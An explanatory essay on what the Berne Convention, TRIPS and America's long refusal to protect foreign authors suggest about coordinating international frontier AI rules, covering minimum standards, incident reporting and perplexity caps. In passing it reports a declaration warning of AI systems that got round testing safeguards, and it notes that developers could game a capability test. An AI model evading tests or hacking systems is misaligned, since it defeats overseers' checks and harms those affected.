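# What intellectual property treaties teach about coordinating international AI rules

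## Copyright across borders and the search for common AI rules

Intellectual property is the body of legal rights over creations such as books, inventions and brand names. Copyright is the branch that covers books, music, films and software. It has always been national law, and no world copyright exists. But under a set of treaties that began with the Berne Convention of 1886, nearly every country has promised to protect foreign authors and to meet common minimum standards in its own law. Between 1886 and 1995, these treaties brought very different copyright laws into partial alignment. Governments now face a similar problem with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They have some national and regional laws and several voluntary declarations, but no treaty that sets safety rules for those models worldwide.

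### A novel in Paris, Brussels and New York

Eugène Sue published *Les Mystères de Paris* in instalments in a Paris newspaper in 1842 and 1843, to enormous success. French law gave him an exclusive right over copies, so a printer in Lyon who reprinted the book without permission committed an offence. A printer in Brussels could legally do the same, because French law did not apply in Belgium and Belgian law did not protect books from Paris publishers. Until 1891, American copyright covered only citizens and residents of the United States, so Harper & Brothers could sell a translation in 1843 without owing Sue anything.

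Each country's copyright law applies only within that country, a rule lawyers call territoriality. *A Brief History of the International IP Regime*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes copyrights and patents as still confined to the country that granted them.

The Brussels printers sold cheap French books in Belgium and across Europe, and some copies slipped back into France. French customs officers could seize those, but they could do nothing about a Brussels edition on sale in Milan. Belgium had little reason to help, because authors and publishers in Paris bore the losses while Belgians got the wages, the profits and the cheap books.

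A treaty between the two countries was the obvious remedy, and France and Belgium signed one in 1852. Other pairs of European states did the same. The method was clumsy, partly because it required so many treaties. Covering every pair among *n* countries takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 treaties, which is 45 for ten countries and 190 for twenty. Reprinting stayed lawful between any two countries without one. The treaties also differed in how long protection lasted, whether it covered translations, and which formalities (registering the book, depositing copies) an author had to complete in each country. Governments attached some of them to commercial treaties, and the copyright clauses could then lapse with the trade deal. Some guaranteed the best terms given to any third country, so a French author's rights in Germany could change because Germany signed a treaty with another country.

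### What states promise one another

The Berne Convention replaced much of this tangle with one agreement among many states. Its central rule, national treatment, requires each member country to give nationals of other member countries the same protection as its own. Belgium, for example, must give Sue the same protection it gives a Belgian novelist.

Giving foreign authors the same protection as domestic ones may not give them much. A country that protects its own authors for five years has to protect foreigners for only five, and a country that protects nobody owes foreigners nothing. So the treaties also set minimum standards, which members' laws may exceed but not fall below. The Berne Convention's present minimum term is 50 years after the author's death, and both the European Union and the United States generally give 70. This is called harmonization, which means bringing national laws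 closer together without making them identical.

AI policy would have the same gap. A rule requiring equal treatment of foreign and domestic developers would do little for safety in a country where domestic developers face no rules. This extrapolation from copyright suggests that an AI agreement would need minimum standards from the start.

A most-favoured-nation rule requires a member country to extend any advantage it gives the nationals of one country to the nationals of all other members. National treatment requires a country only to treat foreigners as well as its own nationals. If Belgium gave British authors a right that it withheld from Belgian authors, national treatment would not help a French author, but a most-favoured-nation rule would. Berne has no general rule of this kind. The TRIPS Agreement of 1995 introduced one for intellectual property, with exceptions.

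Signing a treaty usually shows only that a state intends to join. Ratification is the later formal act by which the state accepts the treaty as binding, often after a vote in parliament. Ten states signed the Berne Convention in 1886, but Liberia did not ratify it, and the convention took effect in December 1887 with nine members. A reservation is a statement by which a joining state excludes or alters a provision for itself. Reservations make joining easier, but they leave members with fewer rules in common. Berne lets some new members use a reservation to apply a weaker rule on translations, while TRIPS allows no reservations without the other members' consent.

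The main copyright treaties came at long and irregular intervals:

| Year | Treaty | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 1886 | Berne Convention | National treatment and a first set of common rules for authors' rights |
| 1952 | Universal Copyright Convention | A looser agreement under UNESCO, which brought in countries outside Berne, among them the United States |
| 1995 | TRIPS (date of entry into force) | Minimum standards for every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO), with trade penalties behind them |
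| 1996 | WIPO Copyright Treaty | Rules for digital copies and online distribution |
| 2013 | Marrakesh Treaty | Compulsory exceptions so that blind and visually impaired readers can obtain accessible copies, including from abroad |

CSIS describes the bureau that administered the Berne Convention from 1893 as an office of seven people. Its successor is the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), now the UN agency for intellectual property. Berne has 181 member states, and TRIPS binds all 166 members of the WTO. The Marrakesh Treaty differs from the others in the table because it mainly aims to secure exceptions for readers rather than strengthen authors' rights.

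### AI rules in December 2026

Most binding AI law is confined to particular jurisdictions, as copyright was in the 1840s. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) describes the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, as the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), it postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 and banned apps that generate fake nude images.

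In the United States, individual states have passed AI laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting limit to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). An Illinois law adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). At the federal level, by contrast, technology executives signed an agreement at a September meeting with President Trump that focuses mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

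AI law is territorial in a slightly different way from Sue's copyright. The AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system on the European market, wherever the company built it. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for governing AI, treats this as a distinct strategy, in which a jurisdiction regulates at home and relies on the effects abroad. But a rule about the European market may never apply to a model that a laboratory trains and uses entirely outside Europe.

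One binding treaty on AI exists, at least on paper. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and sets no technical safety limits for frontier models.

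The UN General Assembly has created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, where the panel released its preliminary report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The panel provides evidence and the Dialogue provides a forum, but neither can impose rules. The panel's evidence may also take time to become influential. One critic cited in *International AI Institutions* points out that almost two decades of international scientific assessments preceded the climate panel that AI proposals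 often copy.

Two declarations from the autumn of 2026 go further in content. The office of Finland's president published the first, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. It warned about capable systems that had got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body. By 25 September the number of countries had risen to 26, not including the United States or China, according to *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (Perspektif, 2026).

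The second is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, which French President Emmanuel Macron convened. Unlike the Berne Convention, it was signed by companies as well as governments. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and channels for sharing warnings about serious incidents. Developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, and to outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The parties commit to even less on an international body, stating only that they see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

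The list of signatories has kept changing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but listed nine companies, omitting Japan's Sakana AI. allAfrica reported that by 23 November Macron was speaking of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

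The wording varies too. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the French original, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), also call for verification, meaning ways for parties to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it. The difference may matter little in a declaration without legal force, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty.

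The absences are more serious. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed as of 10 November, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. Stanciuc also reports that the text contains no shared limits on risk and that the French safety group CeSIA says it lacks teeth.

On 23 November, at the close of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). His proposed elements include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and support to help every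 country implement the measures. One year is short compared with the time it took to agree on the Berne Convention on copyright. The convention was signed in 1886, eight years after Victor Hugo and other writers founded the association that campaigned for it, even though most of the first signatories already had copyright laws. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to follow up.

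### Why a national AI law may not be enough

The main dangers named in the Paris Call are the misuse of models in cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over increasingly autonomous systems. Each of these dangers can cross borders. An attacker in one country can use a model from a second to damage a hospital network in a third, and a pathogen can spread beyond the country where it was made. At the Bridgetown summit, an interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether a frontier laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank on the island, and she said yes. Barbadian law can make the hack illegal, but it has little control over how a foreign company tests its agents beforehand.

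Open-weight models are the closest AI parallel to the Brussels reprint. Their developers publish the model files, which anyone can then copy and run anywhere. Once the files are abroad, the country of release cannot recall them. The Paris signatories acknowledge both the risk that users will remove the safeguards from such models and the benefits of open release for research.

It is harder to say how much harm already crosses borders. Zeng and colleagues cite the EU's cybersecurity agency, which recorded 11,079 incidents between July 2023 and June 2024, of which 322, or about 3 per cent, were cross-border attacks on several EU member states. These figures are weak evidence of how much AI harm crosses borders, because they include incidents that did not involve AI and the cross-border count leaves out attacks from abroad on a single country. The case for common rules rests more on what frontier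 models might do than on measured past damage.

Competition is another reason for common rules. A government that requires costly tests may fear that its developers will fall behind or move somewhere with looser requirements. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres warned in September against a race to the bottom on AI safety and argued that voluntary pauses would not solve the problem while they remained isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied. Zeng and colleagues propose that major economies recognize one another's test results in high-risk areas, partly to stop companies from shopping for the weakest regulator. Developers might also benefit, since one test accepted in several countries would cost less than a separate test in each.

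The comparison with copyright is weaker here. Belgium gained from reprinting while France bore the losses. A country with lax AI rules may gain investment, but it also exposes its own citizens to any resulting harm, so it has a reason for caution that Belgium never had. On the other hand, an agreement among most countries gave authors most of the benefit, since they recovered much of their income if nine in ten reprinters stopped. With the gravest AI risks, a single developer outside the agreement could undo the benefit for everyone. If that is right, a partial AI treaty would be worth less than a partial copyright treaty, however willing its members were.

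### Who has looked to intellectual property

Comparisons between AI rules and intellectual property treaties are rare, and the clearest one is brief. It appears in a report for the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the report, and its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and ZTE. The report surveys five fields in which states already cooperate: nuclear safety, climate change, trade, public health, and aviation and shipping. It includes TRIPS under trade, alongside the WTO's agreements on goods and services, as an agreement that set minimum standards and brought intellectual property into the trading system.

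However, the lesson they take from trade is about settling disputes. They credit the WTO with a binding and efficient procedure and suggest that AI governance needs one that is transparent, impartial and enforceable. This description of the WTO is generous, given that its appeals body lost its quorum in December 2019. They do not ask how reluctant countries came to accept the common minimum standards in TRIPS, which is arguably the more useful question for AI.

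Most other proposals are modelled on fields other than copyright. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy had earned public trust because governments held their makers to account. Researchers have turned to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN agencies for civil aviation and shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. These bodies are attractive models because they deal with safety or crime, and several of them inspect or audit. Copyright treaties protect private rights and leave most enforcement to the owners, but they offer a long record of states with opposed interests and different laws accepting the same minimum standards.

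Any such borrowing needs care. Zeng and colleagues themselves hold that AI governance cannot simply replicate existing institutions, because AI systems change quickly and spread across many fields. *International AI Institutions*, which covers 49 proposals for new AI bodies, adds that analogies with organizations from decades ago often underestimate how far international politics has changed. States now tend to extend existing institutions, and the United States in particular has shifted towards non-binding agreements. The Paris Call fits that trend, whereas TRIPS, which was compulsory for every WTO member, came from an earlier period.

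## Minimum standards in the Berne Convention, and what an AI minimum could contain

The Berne Convention gives a foreign author two sets of rights. Article 5(1) of the current text, published by WIPO, applies in every member country except the work's country of origin. It grants the author the rights each of these countries gives its own nationals, "as well as the rights specially granted by this Convention". The specially granted rights are the minimum standards, which an author can claim even in a country that gives its own citizens less.

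Berne lets a country protect domestic works less than foreign ones, because Article 5(3) leaves protection in a work's country of origin (usually where it was first published) to domestic law. Strictly speaking, Berne's minimum covers only works from abroad. In the United States, for example, the owner of an American work must normally register it before suing for infringement, while the owner of a foreign work does not have to. This matters little in most other countries, since legislators rarely want to treat local authors worse than foreign ones.

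Article 5(2) frees foreign authors from all formalities, including registration. Protection abroad also does not depend on protection at home, so a book that lost its copyright at home through a missed registration can keep it elsewhere. The law of the country where the author claims protection determines the extent of the rights and the remedies a court can order. A publisher who finds pirated copies in three countries therefore has to bring three cases, each under a different country's law.

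Article 7 sets the minimum term at the author's life plus 50 years. For films, members may count 50 years from release instead, and for photographs and applied art the minimum is 25 years from the making of the work. Members may protect works for longer, subject to a rule in Article 7(8) that lawyers call the comparison of terms.

Suppose an author dies in 1960. The home country protects the book for life plus 50 years, and the country where someone wants to use it protects books for life plus 70. Article 7(5) starts both periods on 1 January 1961, so the home term runs to the end of 2010 and the other to the end of 2030. National treatment alone would give the foreign author the later date, but Article 7(8) caps the term at that of the country of origin. Protection abroad therefore also ends with 2010, unless the country of use legislates otherwise. By default, then, a foreign author gets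 the shorter of the two terms.

The comparison gives a country a reason to lengthen its own term, because its authors then gain years of protection abroad as well. The European Union adopted a term of life plus 70 years in 1993 and applies the comparison to works from outside the EU. Supporters of the American extension of 1998 argued that American copyright owners would otherwise miss twenty years of European royalties. The United States does not apply the comparison.

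Article 9(2) lets a member permit copying without the author's consent if the exception meets three conditions, known as the three-step test. The exception must cover "certain special cases", must not conflict with normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. A law that let libraries copy crumbling books to preserve them would probably pass, but one that let schools copy whole textbooks for free would probably fail, since schools are the main market for textbooks. Lawyers still dispute how the test applies to copying for AI training.

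Finally, Article 20 lets members make further agreements among themselves, provided that these give authors more extensive rights or contain nothing contrary to the convention. The WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996 is an agreement of this kind. France and Belgium could agree on a copyright term of life plus 80 years, but not life plus 30. Members can therefore strengthen protection without waiting for the rest, but no group of them can agree to go below the minimum.

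### How the minimum rose between 1886 and 1971

The original text contained much less. Bogsch (1986), in *The First Hundred Years of the Berne Convention*, lists three diplomatic conferences, in 1884, 1885 and 1886, that led to its adoption. It set no general minimum term. Authors had to complete the formalities of their home country, and their exclusive right over translations lasted only ten years from publication. Later conferences filled in the rest:

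| Conference | Main changes |
|---|---|
| Paris, 1896 | A translation right for the full term, if an authorized translation appeared within ten years |
| Berlin, 1908 | No formalities; a full translation right; life plus 50 years as the normal term, though members could keep shorter ones |
| Rome, 1928 | Rights over broadcasting; moral rights, which let authors claim authorship and object to distortion of their work |
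| Brussels, 1948 | Life plus 50 years as a duty |
| Stockholm, 1967 | A general right over copying, together with the three-step test |
| Paris, 1971 | Special licences for developing countries |

The term of protection shows how an optional standard can become binding over time. In 1886 each country chose its own term. Fifteen countries signed the *Revised Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* (1908) in Berlin, which set a term of the author's life plus 50 years but did not make it mandatory. Britain, where copyright had lasted for 42 years or for life plus seven, whichever was longer, adopted the new term in 1911 to implement the Berlin text. Germany extended its term from life plus 30 to life plus 50 in 1934. Several large members had therefore already complied when the Brussels conference made the term mandatory in 1948.

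The Stockholm conference nearly failed. It added a protocol with generous concessions for developing countries, publishers in richer countries objected, and its substantive articles took effect only as part of the 1971 Paris revision. The Paris conference kept Articles 1 to 20 unchanged and replaced the protocol with an appendix that lets authorities in developing countries license translations and reprints without the owner's consent, in return for payment and under strict conditions. The appendix is the only notable reduction in protection in the series of revisions, and few countries have used it. Raising protection was also hard, because a revision needs the agreement of every member that votes and binds only the countries that accept it.

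### What the treaty left to national law

The Berne Convention's substantive articles use some variant of the phrase "a matter for legislation" more than a dozen times. National law decides whether a work must be fixed in some material form, how far copyright covers official texts and industrial designs, how the authorities seize infringing copies, and what damages a court can award. The convention never defines "author", and Article 14bis leaves ownership of the copyright in films to the law of the country where someone claims protection.

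These gaps have practical effects. American law usually treats the studio as the author of a film, while French law gives that status to the director and other people who created it. In 1991 France's highest civil court upheld the right of John Huston's heirs to object to a colourized broadcast of *The Asphalt Jungle*, even though Huston was not the film's author under American law.

Exceptions differ even more. American courts apply fair use, an open standard under which they weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market. EU law has a closed list of exceptions, such as parody and news reporting, and a use outside the list infringes even if it is harmless. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, describes how Google scanned books for Google Books in the United States so that it could rely on fair use. European readers could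 use the service, but the scanning did not infringe copyright in Europe because it had not taken place there.

This vagueness probably helped the convention grow. A government with a fair-use tradition and one with a closed list of exceptions can both accept "certain special cases", because each can read its own law into the words. Compulsory licences for broadcasting and recorded music survived in the same way. The ban on formalities offers a rough comparison. It left little room for interpretation and was one reason the United States stayed out until 1989.

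### From foreign authors to domestic developers

Equal treatment can be equally lax, so an AI agreement would depend almost entirely on its minimum standard. That standard would have to cover a country's own models, whereas Berne tells a country how to treat works from abroad and leaves domestic works to domestic law. The danger that frontier AI poses to other countries comes largely from models that a country's own developers build, so a minimum with Article 5(3)'s exemption would leave out the main source of danger. The comparison of terms would also have to be reversed. Article 7(8) lets a country apply the lower of two levels of protection. In an AI agreement, the same rule would excuse a foreign model from any test that its home country does not require, so a safety agreement would need to apply the higher of the two levels.

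National treatment would still help guard against protectionism. A government could not demand costly audits of foreign models while exempting those of a favored domestic company. Article 20 carries over most easily, since a few cautious countries could agree on tougher tests among themselves while a wider group kept to the common minimum. These adaptations are extrapolations from copyright and remain untested in any AI agreement.

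### Four candidates for a minimum

Existing rules give some idea of what governments might accept. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines laws, official guidance, strategies and bills in the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, from Japan and the United Kingdom to Kenya and Peru. It defines a middle power as a jurisdiction that matters in AI regulation but has no frontier developer, which excludes the United States and China. The comparison covers provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

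The rules overlap considerably in subject matter, with sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions addressing at least three of the four areas. But only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law, and the documents define their terms differently. Of the 101 documents, 42 define general-purpose AI or something like it, including only five of the 20 binding ones. Half of the 52 definitions describe a model, which suggests that the rules apply to its developer, while others describe a system or a service, or just say "AI". A treaty that adopted each country's wording could bind the developer in one country and the hospital or bank using the model in another.

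Four sets of rules address loss of control, for example, but no two share a threshold or trigger. Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives humans. The Australian state of New South Wales asks about real-time kill switches and limits on self-replication. India's guidelines require human approval for critical autonomous actions, and the EU's code of practice contains a duty not to proceed.

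The counts cover only written rules as of 30 July 2026, in a hand-picked sample, and leave out defence and national security. Schwab and colleagues based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, so the EU's full coverage is not very surprising. The low share of binding law may also understate how binding the rules are in practice. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey".

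A compute threshold is the easiest minimum to write down. Duties begin when a developer trains a model with more than a fixed number of arithmetic operations. But existing thresholds differ tenfold. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, while California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would not count as a frontier model in California.

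A compute threshold also becomes less effective as training methods improve, because developers can build an equally capable model with fewer operations, and that model may fall below the threshold. Compute is probably more useful for deciding which developers owe a duty than as the safety standard itself.

Capability tests come closer to measuring the danger, since they examine what a model can do. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification across sixteen jurisdictions. Six are binding, and only two of those, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act, apply to the company that built the model. (Their abstract counts only the EU's.) Ninety of the 136 provide for self-assessment. Tests of human uplift, which measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do, appear twice in the collection. Most provisions that call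 for safety testing name no benchmark and no condition for failure. Governments have agreed that someone should test models, but a treaty would have to define the passing standard from scratch.

A less demanding minimum would require developers to publish safety frameworks that set out how they assess severe risks and what they will do about them, as California already requires and New York soon will. This would be the closest option to Berne's 1886 text, with a duty light enough for many countries to accept quickly. It would still add to existing rules, since fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions in the mapping require anyone to share the result with a named authority. But developers would choose their own limits, so a reckless company and a careful one could both comply.

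Incident reporting is harder to standardize than it looks, because ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own, and only three of the 27 existing provisions state both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. The deadlines themselves are easy to align, though they now differ widely. India's cybersecurity agency asks for reports within six hours, a Brazilian resolution on AI in the courts allows 72 hours, and California allows 15 days.

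Deciding which incidents must be reported is harder than setting a deadline for reporting them. Many countries route AI incidents through channels they built for data breaches, cyberattacks or financial crime, so they may not require a report when an AI agent causes serious harm without leaking personal data, interrupting a service or making a suspicious payment. Reporting also begins only after the event, so it helps others avoid a repeat but does little to prevent a first catastrophe.

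Governments could probably agree soonest on reporting and published frameworks. Capability tests would do more against the gravest risks, but existing laws have the least in common on testing. Berne's members took forty years to turn a copyright term of the author's life plus 50 years from a norm into an obligation. An AI agreement that began with reporting alone would have to progress far faster to matter for the models now in development.

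### Capability limits measured by perplexity

None of the 127 prohibitions in the mapping includes a capability threshold at which it takes effect. OpenAI has suggested a way to set one. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they say the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest perplexity as the measure.

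Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage token by token (a token is a word or part of one) and gives each possible next token a probability. For a passage of *N* tokens, log-perplexity is

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the exponential of *L*, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were tossing a coin between two options each time. With natural logarithms, its log-perplexity would be about 0.69.

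OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the technical case eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argued that progress in prediction drives most advances in AI, and published OpenAI's figures even though this helps competitors. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.7. Developers would commit to stop at a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone.

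Progress is fast enough to leave little room for error in setting such a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to OpenAI's figures for the evaluation group METR and found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. If Pachocki's window uses the same scale, developers would have taken eleven months to cross it at the earlier pace and would take about seven weeks at the newer one.

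A cap on perplexity would catch efficiency gains that a cap on compute misses, as long as those gains improve the base model's predictions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes perplexity as one measure among others and quotes a METR staff member who calls it much better than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

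Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own curve, offered to collaborate on shared measures and called perplexity an excellent research tool. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards. The score describes the model before that stage. A developer could also stay under a limit by making a base model look worse on the test text than it is.

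Some evidence supports the first of these objections. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same perplexity but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure the leak across open-weight reasoning models. At a fixed perplexity, their scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same held for the leading closed models, which Ivanov does not assume, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. That is a serious leak, but a treaty that halved the speed would still achieve a lot.

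Companies' models are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token and would make them look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Measuring perplexity per character would remove that distortion, but the companies would still need a common test text and rules for handling it.

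The proposal also lacks most of what would make it a minimum standard in Berne's sense. Constantin notes that it does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. It addresses companies, whereas Berne binds states. Compliance would also be harder to check, because a perplexity score comes from the developer's own unreleased model, while anyone can read a country's statute to see whether it protects books for life plus 50 years.

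### Whether fragmentation is acceptable

All this effort would be unnecessary if countries could live with different AI rules, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues they can. On this view, hope for a single global system ended in 2025, and the rules that matter will emerge where people use AI, such as in banks, pharmaceutical laboratories and city governments. A rule for credit decisions need not resemble a rule for drug discovery, and neither has to be the same in every country.

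Lancieri and colleagues offer some support, arguing that local rules are cheaper to enforce and that domestic law can handle most conduct well enough. They expect a mixture of fragmentation and occasional cooperation on AI, because governments have too much at stake to let others set their rules. Different rules may also cost large developers less than expected. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork, although they note that frontier models may be an exception if safety rules require changes to the model itself.

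The usual concern is that developers will exploit gaps between countries' rules. Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of United Nations University, warns in *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) that companies may move development to places with fewer restrictions, so that avoiding safety rules becomes a competitive advantage. Small firms also suffer because they cannot afford lawyers for dozens of regimes. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) gives a sense of the burden, with datasets that cover more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 AI-related standards.

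Marwala thinks a single global regulator is unlikely and proposes that countries recognize one another's core safety standards and require auditable records of a model's training and testing as a condition of market access. Faveri and colleagues want national rules to overlap deliberately, for instance by having several countries write the same technical standards into law. Both proposals would leave room for national variation around a shared core, much as Berne does.

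However, the predicted race to the bottom is uncertain. Lancieri and colleagues observe that companies rarely move production abroad to escape a new regulation, partly because governments can extend their laws to cover conduct elsewhere. A better reason for common rules is that some dangers are determined before anyone uses a model, while the case for fragmentation concerns how AI is used. France and Kenya can sensibly have different rules on AI in lending. But whether a model can produce sexual images of children, an example from Schwab and colleagues, depends on its training data and safety tuning. The developer makes those choices in one country, and they affect every country where the model is used.

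## Countries that stayed outside, and what brought them in

A minimum standard binds only the countries that accept it. A holdout is a country that stays outside an agreement that is less effective without it. The United States was the most important holdout for most of the Berne Convention's history. It sent an observer to the founding conference in 1886 but did not join until 1989.

### A hundred years of lawful reprinting

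The first American copyright act, passed in 1790, protected citizens and residents but expressly allowed anyone to reprint foreign authors' books. Charles Dickens asked for a change in the law when he visited in 1842. According to American Heritage's *Copy Wrong*, his audience applauded wildly, but the next day's newspapers accused him of bad taste. Britain was willing to protect foreign writers if their countries reciprocated, but American publishers refused to consider such an arrangement.

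*How the United States Stopped Being a Pirate Nation* (Rothchild, 2024) identifies those publishers as the main opponents of reform from the 1830s onwards. They objected to paying negotiated royalties to British authors, and objected even more to new competitors in the American market. Reformers failed for more than fifty years. The United States and Britain signed a treaty in 1853, but the Senate never approved it.

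*Without Copyrights*, Robert Spoo's history of literary piracy, describes a custom among reprint publishers called the "courtesy of the trade", which gave the first house to announce a foreign book an informal exclusive right to it. Houses also often paid British authors for early proofs, because a few days' head start was worth money. The custom held while a few established firms dealt with one another year after year and could punish a rival who broke it. In the 1870s newcomers ignored it and sold British novels in cheap series for ten or twenty cents. Reprinting became much less profitable for the established publishers, and many of them came to support copyright for foreign authors.

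Voluntary safety commitments among AI developers may have the same weakness. They are easiest to sustain among a few companies that watch one another closely, and a newcomer with a cheaper model has little reason to honour them. Leading developers might also come to favour binding rules for commercial reasons, as the publishers did.

The International Copyright Act of 1891 let foreigners obtain copyright if the President had proclaimed that their country gave Americans comparable protection. Congress also required books to be typeset in America, because printers' unions still feared that copyright would send that work to Britain. Two copies had to reach the Librarian of Congress by the day of first publication anywhere, so a British novelist needed an American edition before the book came out in London. Famous authors could usually arrange one, but unknown authors often could not.

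James Joyce's *Ulysses*, published in Paris in 1922, never met the manufacturing requirement for US copyright. When Samuel Roth reprinted parts of it in New York, Joyce sued, but the order he won in 1928 only stopped Roth from using his name. Congress narrowed the requirement in stages and let it expire in 1986.

### Who gained from piracy

*Does Copyright Piracy Pay?* (2004), by the economic historian B. Zorina Khan, studies how the lack of international copyright affected American publishers, writers and readers. The evidence includes copyright registrations, lawsuits and the accounts of a major publishing company. Khan assembled 2,658 book prices and 1,500 observations of profit margins from 1832 to 1858, and a sample of 1,367 literary authors from 1790 to 1920.

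Khan's regressions, which estimate the influence of several factors at once, did not support reformers' complaint that cheap foreign books were undercutting American ones. They also showed no evidence that the lack of legal copyright hurt publishers' profits, which is consistent with the account of trade courtesy.

The evidence on writers is more mixed. Between 1790 and 1829, two-thirds of bestselling fiction writers were foreign. American writers became markedly more successful after the 1830s and were the majority of bestselling authors by the early twentieth century. Khan allows that either a natural development or the 1891 change in the law could explain the long decline in foreign authorship, but the law cannot explain all of it, since the shift began about fifty years earlier. Khan found no evidence that the lack of international copyright discouraged Americans from writing for a living,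 although the effect of the reform varied with the type of book.

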